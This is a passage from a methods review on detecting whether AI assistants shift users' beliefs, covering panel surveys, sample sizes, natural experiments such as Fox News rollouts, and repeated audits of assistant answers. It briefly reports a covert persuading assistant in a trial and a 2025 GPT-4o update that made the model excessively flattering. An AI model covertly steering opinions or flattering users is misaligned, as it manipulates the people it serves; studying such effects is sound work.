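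In theory, whether retraining makes a population worse informed depends on how often companies do it and whose data they use. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from a weighted average of people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates slowly, some choices of weights bring the group closer to the truth across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does so reliably, because the AI mostly relearns beliefs it has already influenced. Systems that each learn from a local group or a single topic improve learning in every case the model covers.

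### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over roughly a year. They reasoned that if new versions of a model repeat what earlier users believed, users' messages should become less varied after each new version arrives.

They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages:

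diversity = 1 − log R / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree. For each pair, the researchers divided T by the number of concepts on the smallest branch containing both, and R is the average of these ratios. The measure is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all are identical. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

On these concepts, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These shifts were statistically significant, but the researchers show their size only in a chart. Over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, although a steady loss of variety should have lowered it in both.

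A separate analysis followed around 200 of the heaviest users and allowed for who they were, the date and their language. It does allow an estimate of size. Lineage diversity fell by 106 units per new version, on a scale where the unexplained variation has an SD of about 965, so the drop was

106 / 965 ≈ 0.11 SD

This fall was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Two other measures of variety in the same kinds of concepts also fell by about 0.11 SD, and those falls were significant. The remaining three measures hardly changed.

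Lineage diversity can fall sharply when one subject becomes popular. Suppose a tree has a million concepts and users mention only unrelated ones, so that diversity is 1. If one subject grew to 10% of all mentions, 1% of pairs would be identical, R would rise to about 10,000, and diversity would fall to 0.33. A war or an election could do this without changing anyone's opinion. The measure also doesn't distinguish between opposing views, so messages for and against abortion count as similar.

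The researchers looked for sudden changes in trend because most other influences on users' messages change gradually. But a new version can also attract different people or encourage different uses. The researchers suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Following the same users helps with changes in who uses a version, but not with changes in what they use it for. The model that extracted the concepts also read both sides of each conversation, so a change in ChatGPT's replies may have affected which concepts it attributed to users.

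Even if new versions did reduce variety, something other than retraining on users' beliefs could be the cause. A version that was better at programming or gave shorter answers could also change what people wrote. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A simple check would be to apply the same test to dates without a new version. If it often found similar drops, the link to new versions would be doubtful. For stronger evidence, a company could train two otherwise identical models, one with recent user data and one without, and randomly assign users to them. If people's beliefs became equally uniform with both, retraining on user data would not be the reason.

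## Panel surveys and the size of sample they need

The feedback loops in these models could take years to move opinion, but trials of assistants have lasted only a few weeks. Surveys can cover the longer period, since polling organisations have asked the public some questions for decades. They could add questions on subjects that people discuss with assistants.

Many tracking polls question a new sample each time. If support for rent control goes from 50% to 52%, some people may have changed their minds, or the second sample may contain more supporters. A *panel survey* asks the same people the same questions at several dates, so researchers can see how each person's answers change. If support stays at 50%, a panel can also show whether everyone kept their view or whether 10% of people switched in each direction. However, panel members can drop out or grow used to the questions, and using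 a new sample each time avoids both problems.

### Sample sizes for a small shift

The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion by 0.034 SD. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of that size between people who use assistants and people who do not. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in SD. For d = 0.034, this is about 13,600.

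A panel needs fewer people, because most of the variation in opinion already existed at the earlier date. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the earlier answers account for a share r² of the variance in the later ones, and researchers can remove that share. With r = 0.8, each group needs only

(1 − 0.8²) × 13,600 ≈ 4,900

people. The precision of Velez and colleagues' trial corresponds to an r of about 0.9, but they combined three questions about universal basic income and waited only a few months. A single question repeated after several years would probably have a lower correlation. If r were 0.5, each group would need 10,200 people.

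A shift in the whole population is harder to detect, because non-users dilute it. If half the population uses assistants, as in the United States, and these users move by 0.034 SD, the average moves by 0.017 SD, or less than one percentage point on an evenly divided question. Since halving the effect quadruples the sample, two separate polls would need about 54,000 people each. If a panel asked the same people twice, it would need only

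n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − 0.8) / 0.017² ≈ 10,900

people in total. The panel would show that opinion had moved, but not that assistants had moved it.

### How large real surveys are

Pew surveys a standing panel of American adults. Gottfried and colleagues had 5,119 respondents, and *Anamnesis* (2026), a paper on simulating survey answers, lists three earlier surveys of the panel with 2,537 to 10,916 respondents. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 British general election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in late 2025 for the first wave of the *Anthropic Public Record*, a project of the company behind Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

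The table gives the minimum detectable effect if each survey were repeated with new people or with the same people (assuming r = 0.8).

| Survey | Respondents | New people each time | Same people twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2024 | 2,499 | 0.079 SD | 0.035 SD |
| Pew, 2026 | 5,119 | 0.055 SD | 0.025 SD |
| Pew, 2021 | 10,916 | 0.038 SD | 0.017 SD |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 51,993 | 0.017 SD | 0.008 SD |

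These figures are too optimistic because they are calculated as if every respondent counted equally. Pollsters give some people more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, and this weighting makes the estimates less precise. Anthropic reports a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points, the same as for an unweighted random sample of about 27,000 people. Two such surveys, each with new respondents, could therefore reliably detect a shift of about 0.024 SD, but not one of 0.017 SD.

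Anthropic's survey asked about people's hopes and fears about AI, how well they thought it could do various jobs, whom they trusted to make decisions about it, and how far the government should regulate it. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey and treats the first wave as a baseline for attitudes to AI. To look for a diffuse belief shift, it would have to add questions on subjects such as rent control or crime.

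### What existing surveys have found

No published panel survey appears to have tested whether using an assistant changes people's political or factual beliefs. Most measure how many people use AI and what they think of it. The AI Security Institute, for example, found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. It added that evidence about effects on political beliefs was scarce.

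Some surveys compare the attitudes of users and non-users at one date. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses from AI, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Selection could explain this gap, and Anthropic thinks selection probably explains why the heaviest users were less worried about AI in general. Nearly two-thirds of those users said they adopted new technology early, compared with 30% of the public.

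Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, used answers from 4,538 members of Pew's panel to study whether generative AI users had different attitudes to AI in general. They adjusted for demographic differences, but they had only one wave of data and called this part of the study exploratory and non-causal.

The weekly surveys in Velez and colleagues' trial are the closest thing to a panel test, but the researchers assigned each participant an assistant, whereas people in an ordinary panel choose their own.

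### When users were already changing

*Difference-in-differences* analysis compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. If support for a basic income rises by 3 percentage points among people who have started using an assistant and by 1 point among people who have not, the estimated effect is 2 points. The method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, which comparing heavy and light television viewers at a single date could not do. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without assistants.

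That assumption can easily fail. Someone who loses their job may become more favourable to a basic income and start using a chatbot to write applications in the same month. The panel would then show their opinion changing just as they started using the assistant, even if the assistant had no influence. Researchers can check for this by surveying people at least twice before they start using an assistant. If future users were already moving towards a basic income at the same rate, the later movement is poor evidence that the assistant had an effect.

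This check needs a large sample too. Velez and colleagues ran a similar one on two groups that had both used the unmodified assistant, and found a difference of −0.009 SD with a standard error of 0.024. With 1,412 people, they would usually have detected only a gap of about 0.07 SD or more, twice the effect they were looking for. They had little reason to expect a gap, because people were randomly assigned to the groups. In an ordinary panel, without random assignment, a gap of 0.05 SD could go unnoticed and then be mistaken for an effect of assistants.

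New users are also scarce. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, although Pew changed the question in the meantime. If nobody stopped using it, a panel of 10,000 would contain about 1,000 new users and 5,600 people who still did not use it. Even with r = 0.8, its minimum detectable effect would be

2.8 × 0.6 × √(1/1,000 + 1/5,600) ≈ 0.058 SD

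where 0.6 is the square root of 1 − 0.8². To detect 0.034 SD, the panel would need almost 29,000 members.

### Events that affect the groups differently

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. The overall rise was small because a 9-point fall among Republicans partly offset a 20-point rise among Democrats. The parties probably moved in opposite directions because the presidency changed hands between the surveys.

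An event like this can look like an effect of assistants if the two parties use them at different rates. Suppose that 55% of users are Democrats and 45% Republicans, and that the shares are the other way round among non-users. Lack of confidence would then rise by

- 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 9 ≈ 7 points among users
- 0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 9 ≈ 4 points among non-users

The 3-point difference is about 0.06 SD, well above the covert assistant's effect. Researchers can easily correct for party, but they also have to correct for every other characteristic that affects both assistant use and reactions to the news.

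Shorter gaps between waves leave less time for outside events to affect people's answers. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a three-wave panel on economic confidence in the autumn of 2026. Little happened between the first two waves, but the midterm elections and a fall in share prices came between the second and third. But a slow shift may be visible only over periods long enough to include many such events.

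### Who stops answering

The same panel began with 1,999 people. Four weeks later 1,399 answered, and after another four weeks 1,036 did, or 52% of the original group. Even small differences in who leaves can look like a change in opinion. If half of a panel supports rent control at first, and 83% of supporters but only 80% of opponents stay, support among the remaining members is 50.9%, an apparent rise of about 0.018 SD even though nobody has changed their mind.

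Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered both times. But the result will still be wrong if people who changed their minds were more likely to leave. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a small study that interviewed people about AI in museums over several years, started with 23 participants and ended with 19. One of those who left had been among the strongest opponents of AI, and the study acknowledges that such departures may have made resistance seem to soften. It also notes that the yearly interviews may have led participants to think about AI more, an effect called *panel conditioning*.

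Researchers often compare the people who drop out of a panel with those who stay. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 82% of participants returned after at least four weeks, and dropout did not differ significantly by party, race, sex or education. Researchers can compare only the characteristics they recorded, which rarely include openness to persuasion.

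Many people never join a panel in the first place. For Pew's February 2026 survey, 12% of the people approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 40% of these were still active, and 87% of the members selected took part:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03

Pew weights the remaining 3% to match the population on age, education, past vote and other characteristics. This weighting works well for many purposes but cannot correct for differences Pew doesn't measure.

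### What people misreport

Surveys usually rely on people to say how they use assistants, and people are often wrong. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans to rank the ways they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then compared the rankings with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent type of use. Participants tended to underestimate how often they asked the assistant to judge or decide for them. A model classified their messages, and some participants may have understood the categories differently from how it applied them, although 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

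People also predict their own AI use badly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task.

Random mistakes in reporting AI use make an effect look smaller. If one in five users says they don't use it, and one in five non-users says they do, the measured difference between two equal groups shrinks to 60% of its true size. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8, from 4,900 to about 13,600 per group, which cancels the benefit of using the earlier answers. Most people probably know whether they use ChatGPT, but they are less likely to remember whether they asked it about rent control last spring.

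Assistants can also distort survey answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used participants' ChatGPT histories to check for this on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, and about 55% of those assisted submissions involved a subjective response such as an attitude or preference. If 0.55% of respondents gave the assistant's opinion in place of their own, and the two differed by 1 SD, the average would move by 0.0055 SD, about a third of the 0.017 SD population shift, without any change in what people believe.

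### Linking answers to conversations

Researchers can measure exposure much better if people let them see what the assistant told them. ChatGPT users can obtain and donate their conversation histories, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 300 who did so and then answered a survey. The histories contain the assistant's dated replies, so they can partly make up for the lack of a public archive. Cheng and colleagues studied histories that went back as far as December 2022. Researchers who have asked a panel about politics for years could therefore request its members' histories now and reconstruct what some of them had read.

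Knowing which users discussed a topic with an assistant can greatly reduce the sample needed. If one user in ten discusses rent control with an assistant and this moves their views by 0.1 SD, the average effect across users is 0.01 SD. Detecting it by comparing users with non-users takes about 56,000 people per group, even with r = 0.8. If histories show who had these conversations, comparing about 560 of those users with 560 others is enough. Finding the first 560 would still take about 5,600 donors, far more than any of these studies had.

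People who ask an AI assistant about rent control may already be reconsidering it, so chat histories do not remove selection bias. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing people who asked similar questions but got answers with different slants.

Donors are a minority even among people who meet a study's requirements. Of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users in an earlier study that Sehgal and colleagues drew on, 767 (27%) donated their histories. When the researchers later asked these donors for their Prolific records as well, 425 agreed. They used ChatGPT about as often as those who declined, which is reassuring, but the comparison included only people who had already donated once. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who shared conversations from the companion app Character.AI were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves.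 It adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, so the correction depends on how accurate that model is.

A panel needs to match each person's chat history with their survey answers, and privacy protection can make this impossible. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) found that people were more willing to share conversations if researchers anonymised them, and less willing if researchers kept them for long. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) kept no record of which of its 36 students had donated which history, so nobody could add survey answers later.

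Cheng and colleagues found a partial solution, a tool that used Google's Gemini to label each message so that participants passed on only the labels and summary figures. A similar tool could label the slant of an assistant's replies without showing researchers the text. Cheng's tool also showed participants the results, after which 19 of the 52 said they intended to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions. A panel should therefore withhold this feedback until after the last survey, because seeing it may change the behaviour the panel is meant to measure.

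A ChatGPT history also omits other assistants, and 76.5% of the people Sehgal and colleagues studied used at least one other AI service more than once a month. Software that records browsing can cover several assistants. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that saves pages as the user saw them, which could include an assistant's replies. More than 1,000 members of a German academic panel have used it over more than two years. The panel's GESIS data from the 2024 European elections combine browsing records with questions on political attitudes, and outside researchers can propose new questions.

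GESIS invited only people who went online on a desktop computer with a supported browser, so the records miss conversations on phones. With 1,000 people in two equal groups and r = 0.8, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.11 SD. American samples are similar in size. *Exposed* (2025) used browsing records from 1,200 YouGov panel members, who closely resembled the adult population in age, race and education. People who accept tracking may still differ from others in how much they trust technology.

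Companies can link far more conversations. The market research firm MFour advertises more than a million ChatGPT conversations from paid volunteers, which it says it can match to the same people's survey answers and purchases. AI companies don't need donations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) connected survey answers to users' internal account identifiers and compared them with automatic labels of their conversations. The survey had 11 questions, mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and appeared in a pop-up that users could ignore.

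## Natural experiments from launches, updates and outages

People choose whether to use an assistant and what to ask it, which is a problem even for a company that can match survey answers to conversations. Researchers can get around this with a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that exposes some people and not others in a nearly random way, such as a launch that reaches one region a year before another. They can study the event long afterwards if somebody recorded who was exposed and what people believed before and after it.

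The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose an assistant that favours rent control launches in region A in March and in region B a year later. A poll in both regions asks about rent control just before the first launch and again ten months after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (has the assistant) | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| Region B (does not have it yet) | 46% | 48% | +2 |
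| Difference in changes | | | +1 |

The estimated effect is 1 percentage point. As in a panel survey, the estimate depends on *parallel trends*, which here means that without the assistant, support in region A would also have risen by 2 points. Researchers can check whether support in the two regions moved together in earlier years. Even if it did, two regions are weak evidence, however many people the poll questions, because a rent strike in region A could also have caused the extra rise. Hundreds of towns that got the assistant at different times would provide much stronger evidence.

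### Fox News, town by town

Fox News launched in October 1996 and spread through the United States in roughly this way, as local cable companies, which had limited room for channels, added it in different years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan studied 9,256 towns, a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without it.

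| | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with Fox News | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 |
| Towns without Fox News | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 |
| Difference in changes | | | −1.2 |

The towns with Fox News were larger and more urban than those without it, and their cable systems carried 45 channels on average, compared with 25. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore gave more weight to towns with more voters, adjusted for demographics and cable systems, and compared towns within the same area. They estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 points in comparisons within congressional districts and by 0.7 points within counties. Using only the raw figures above, the estimate would be a 1.2-point decrease.

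These adjustments changed the estimate by more than the effect itself, so the result depends on whether they made the towns comparable. The evidence that they did is fairly good. After the adjustments, a town's vote in 1996 did not predict whether it had Fox News in 2000. The researchers also found no significant effect on elections before the channel existed, although those tests would usually have missed a difference in trends of less than about 0.7 points. A more precise test used towns that got Fox News between 2000 and 2003. If cable companies had been adding the channel where Republicans were already gaining, these towns should have swung more towards the party before it arrived. Their estimated extra swing was −0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.12.

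An earlier draft of the same study found no effect. It gave small towns the same weight as large ones, covered four fewer states, and included several hundred towns with unreliable data. The later choices are easy to defend, but reasonable choices can make an effect of half a point appear or disappear.

An ordinary survey is far too small to detect a shift of half a percentage point. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect one because they used election results, which count every voter. They estimated that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes nationwide, including about 10,800 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. The effect showed no sign of fading by 2004, but people in these towns could still watch the channel.

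### Channel numbers as a record of exposure

By 2002, the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox News, leaving few towns without it for comparison. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and the number depended largely on which slots a cable system had free when it added the channel.

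A cable channel number lower by one standard deviation led people to watch Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes a week and raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points in 2008. The channel number serves as an *instrument*, something that changes exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. To check the second condition, Martin and Yurukoglu looked at satellite subscribers, who all had the same national channel list. If cable companies had given Fox News low numbers where people already liked it, satellite subscribers in those places should have watched more of it too, but they did not.

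The main dispute concerns what the 0.3 points imply. If every minute has the same effect, an extra hour a week is worth

0.3 × 60 / 2.5 = 7.2 points

Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which people choose channels and gradually change their views. In this model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008. *No, I don't buy that claim* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, objects that these figures extrapolate far beyond the 2.5 minutes in the data and assume that nothing else would have changed without Fox News. It also objects that published effects tend to be too large because researchers discard estimates near zero, which is the only one of these objections that casts doubt on the 0.3-point estimate.

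Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan had used a printed directory of cable systems, while Martin and Yurukoglu had data from the ratings company Nielsen. Their updated estimate for the 2007 study is 0.26 to 0.36 points, fairly close to the 0.46 points from their own model.

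*Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) used the same channel-number records to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, about 15 years after it arose. It found that Fox News did not noticeably increase the size of the movement's first rallies in early 2009, but later brought Tea Party candidates more donations and more primary votes, effects that a survey in the spring of 2009 would have missed.

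To study AI assistants in this way, researchers would need a dated record of which version each group of users had. They would also need something that, like a channel number, affects which assistant people use but doesn't depend on their beliefs. A university's contract to give students free access to a particular assistant might work, since few people choose a university for the assistant it provides.

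### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in much of the world at once on 30 November 2022, which left no unexposed towns to use as a comparison. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used the previous year instead. The study collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. It measured the change from the three months before the launch to the three months after, and compared it with the change over the same months a year earlier.

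The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the launch, comments by liberal and conservative users each moved 0.003 toward their own side. Most comments score close to zero, so they calculate that a shift this small would put a typical partisan comment among the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic.

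The way the researchers classified authors could explain the apparent polarisation. They counted people as liberal or conservative according to their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Some of these people had just happened to post unusually liberal comments that autumn, and their later comments would tend to return to normal (*regression to the mean*). Suppose that liberal authors' comments averaged −0.013 in autumn 2021 and −0.010 in every later period. The estimated effect of ChatGPT would then be

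(−0.010 + 0.010) − (−0.010 + 0.013) = −0.003

even if ChatGPT had changed nothing. Conservative authors would show the opposite shift, and neutral authors almost none. The shift would also be largest among people who seldom comment, because a few comments are a poor guide to someone's usual slant. Wang and colleagues found all of these patterns, and attribute the last one to infrequent commenters relying more on ChatGPT.

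They did repeat the analysis with false launch dates and found no polarisation. But the error depends on the classification period ending just as the "after" months begin, so a test with other dates might not reveal it. Classifying people only by their comments from June to August 2021 would be a better test.

Regression to the mean does not explain the fall in toxicity, because the researchers did not classify anyone by toxicity. However, the "before" months included a midterm election campaign in 2022 but not in 2021, so the discussion may simply have calmed down after the vote.

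Wang and colleagues also suggest a mechanism: AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer. They had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they treated as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that scored least human on a detector. Nine of the twelve months in the data came before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written many of these comments without AI. The researchers say their results concern what people expressed on the forum, not what they believed.

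### A launch that reached Australia late

In October 2023, the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafted petitions with AI. Australians got it eleven weeks later, which made them a proper comparison group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed similar trends before the tool launched.

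Access to the tool made the typical petition 54 words longer, an increase of about half. It also made petitions 23% more similar to each other on a measure that compares their meaning. But it didn't make them more successful. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

The study estimates the effect of access rather than use, so it doesn't need to identify which petitions AI wrote. This avoids the main weakness of the Reddit study's mechanism test. The main comparison relies on a single country, though the results were similar when the researchers added New Zealand and India. The study measured petitions and responses to them, not opinions. With polls in all four countries, researchers could have used the same delay to look for a belief shift, though eleven weeks would have been long enough to detect only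 a fairly fast one.

### Chatbot words in human speech

The best evidence that assistants have influenced people even when they are not using them concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve", "meticulous" and some other words far more often than people did. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these words had spread into speech. The current version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, selected with software that distinguishes spontaneous conversation from scripted speech.

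Since they had no country without ChatGPT to compare with, they compared words. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a *synthetic control* from words that it neither favours nor avoids:

synthetic frequency = w₁ × frequency of word 1 + w₂ × frequency of word 2 + …

They chose the weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1, so that the mixture followed the real word as closely as possible before the launch. Any gap between the two after the launch is the estimated effect. To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the procedure for the comparison words.

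Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44% more often than the synthetic control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). Only about 1% of comparison words had a gap as unusual. The rise was about 30% on education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, with a slight fall on sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers tested 28 earlier dates as false launches, these words showed no average rise.

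The rise in "delve" later reversed, and by the end of the data its use in the general sample was 35% below the synthetic control. Newer models used the word less, and people had begun to associate it with AI. Anyone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise and concluded that ChatGPT made "delve" rarer.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about its choice of words.

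Other researchers have found similar but more modest changes. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise of AI-associated words in unscripted speech, while ordinary words rose and fell about equally often. It warns that the rise cannot be definitively attributed to language models without a counterfactual. "Align", for instance, may have become more common for other reasons. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that these words became more common in news writing, though less sharply than in scientific English. But journalists may have published text that a model wrote, so this is weaker evidence about their own vocabulary than speech would be.

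These findings are evidence that many people adopted language that came from the assistants, but not that their beliefs changed. A person who says "delve" instead of "explore" can hold the same opinions as before. Speakers may also have picked the word up from colleagues without ever using ChatGPT. Some words do carry a position, such as "death tax", the Republican term for what Democrats call the estate tax, but even switching between the two terms would not show that someone had changed their mind about the tax.

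The method could still help detect belief shifts if researchers used survey questions instead of words. If an update changed an assistant's tone on rent control, they could combine opinion trends on subjects the update didn't affect into a synthetic control, to estimate what support for rent control would have been without the update. But they would need years of regular polling on many subjects, and opinions on related subjects might shift together.

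### Bans and outages

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. It restored access on 28 April. Several studies have used the ban as a natural experiment to measure the effect on programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian software developers with those in France and Portugal. The ban did not fully cut Italians off from AI tools, however. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell considerably but soon recovered as Italians found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available.

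These studies measured work rather than opinions, and the ban was probably too short to reveal a belief shift. Suppose a tenth of Italians used ChatGPT, and four weeks without it changed their opinions by 0.034 SD, as much as eight weeks of covert argument did in Velez and colleagues' trial. The national average would move by 0.0034 SD. Detecting that shift would take about 490,000 people in Italy and as many in a comparison country, even in a panel with a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers. And if ChatGPT's earlier influence had lasted, a month without it would have barely changed opinions.

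Outages are shorter still, but they come without warning and there are many of them. Singapore Management University reports that share trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether ChatGPT makes small investors trade alike. It compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This works for trading because investors act within minutes. A typical user might miss one conversation during an outage of a few hours, which is far too little to change an opinion measurably. Outages could still help researchers identify which groups depend on an assistant, and therefore where to look for longer-term effects.

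### Updates that reach everyone at once

Updates to an existing assistant resemble a change in tone more closely than bans do. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering and agreeable that users complained. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT users worldwide were exposed to it for a few days.

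A poll would probably have missed any effect. If a polling company had questioned 1,000 new people a day, four days of the update and the four days before it would have given a minimum detectable effect of

2.8 × √(2/4,000) ≈ 0.063 SD

If one adult in five used ChatGPT during those days, those users' opinions would have had to move by more than 0.3 SD, nearly as much as after the openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial. An agreeable assistant could also have made opinions more spread out without changing the average.

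The update was released worldwide, so no comparable group went without it. People who used Claude or no assistant saw the same news that week, but they differed from ChatGPT users in other ways. Comparing topics wouldn't help either, because the flattery affected conversations about everything. OpenAI had a comparison group before the release, when it tested the update on a small number of users. But outsiders could not survey those users, and the test measured whether people liked the model rather than what they came to believe.

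A change to an assistant's system prompt usually affects everyone who uses that app, and it lasts until the next change, which may be hours or months later. Subjects the change does not affect can again serve as a comparison. For example, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that one line in Grok's published instructions strongly affected how it explained posts about abortion. If X removed that line, researchers could compare Grok users' opinions on abortion with their opinions on subjects it had not affected.

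Researchers also need to know when the change happened, but Metaxa and Engler point out that companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts. If researchers compare the three months before and after the date they think a change happened, but it really happened a month earlier, a third of their "before" period falls after the change. An immediate and lasting effect would then look a third smaller than it is.

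When a company retires a model, the people still using it have to switch, while those already on its replacement see no change. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after a known date, and because the change is usually permanent, a slow effect has time to appear. But people who stay with an old model may be unusually attached to its manner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then gave paying users the old model back within days after protests. A comparison of those who returned to GPT-4o with those who stayed on GPT-5 would have the same selection problem as an ordinary panel, because both groups chose their assistant.

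## Repeated audits of what assistants say

Researchers can find the date of an unannounced update with a *longitudinal audit*, which means asking an assistant the same questions at regular intervals and recording how its answers change.

### How an audit works

An auditor checking what assistants say about rent control would start with a fixed list of prompts. Some would be neutral, such as a question about what rent control does to a city. Others would be pairs of requests that are identical except for the side they ask for, such as a speech in favour and a speech against. If the assistant argues confidently for a page on one side and writes two hedged paragraphs on the other, the wording of the requests cannot explain the difference.

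The auditor asks each question many times, because answers vary by chance, and codes every answer for several qualities:

- stance, or which side the answer supports, if any
- emphasis, such as which side comes first and how much space it gets
- omission of any of the main arguments
- confidence, for example how often words like "might" or "clearly" appear
- refusal to answer all or part of the question

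People or a model can do the coding. Human coders should not know the date of an answer, because someone who expects that an update moved the assistant to the left may see a shift that isn't there.

The last step is to test whether the answers changed between two dates. Detecting the rise from 50% to 52% in the rent control example takes about 9,800 answers from each version, or 490 questions asked 20 times each. But an update may affect some questions more than others. If the rise averages 2 percentage points with an SD of 10 points across questions, the number of questions needed is

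n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10² + 2 × 0.25/20) / 0.02² ≈ 690

In the second bracket, 0.10² is the variation between questions and 2 × 0.25/20 is the chance variation between repeated answers. Asking each question 1,000 times would almost eliminate the chance variation, but the auditor would still need about 200 questions.

### Why one audit is not enough

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits fail because assistants are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. They are dynamic because their answers vary by chance and change when companies alter a model, its instructions or the web pages it can search. They are ephemeral because most answers leave no record. They are embedded in products with their own filters and other software, so one model can give different answers in two apps. They are personalised because memory features, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and its rivals later adopted,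 let earlier conversations affect new answers.

Repeating an audit helps to record answers that change or disappear, but it can't recover answers from before the first audit. To account for assistants being built into other products and personalised to users, auditors would have to question the finished product, using accounts with histories like those of real users.

### Refusals on Israel and abortion

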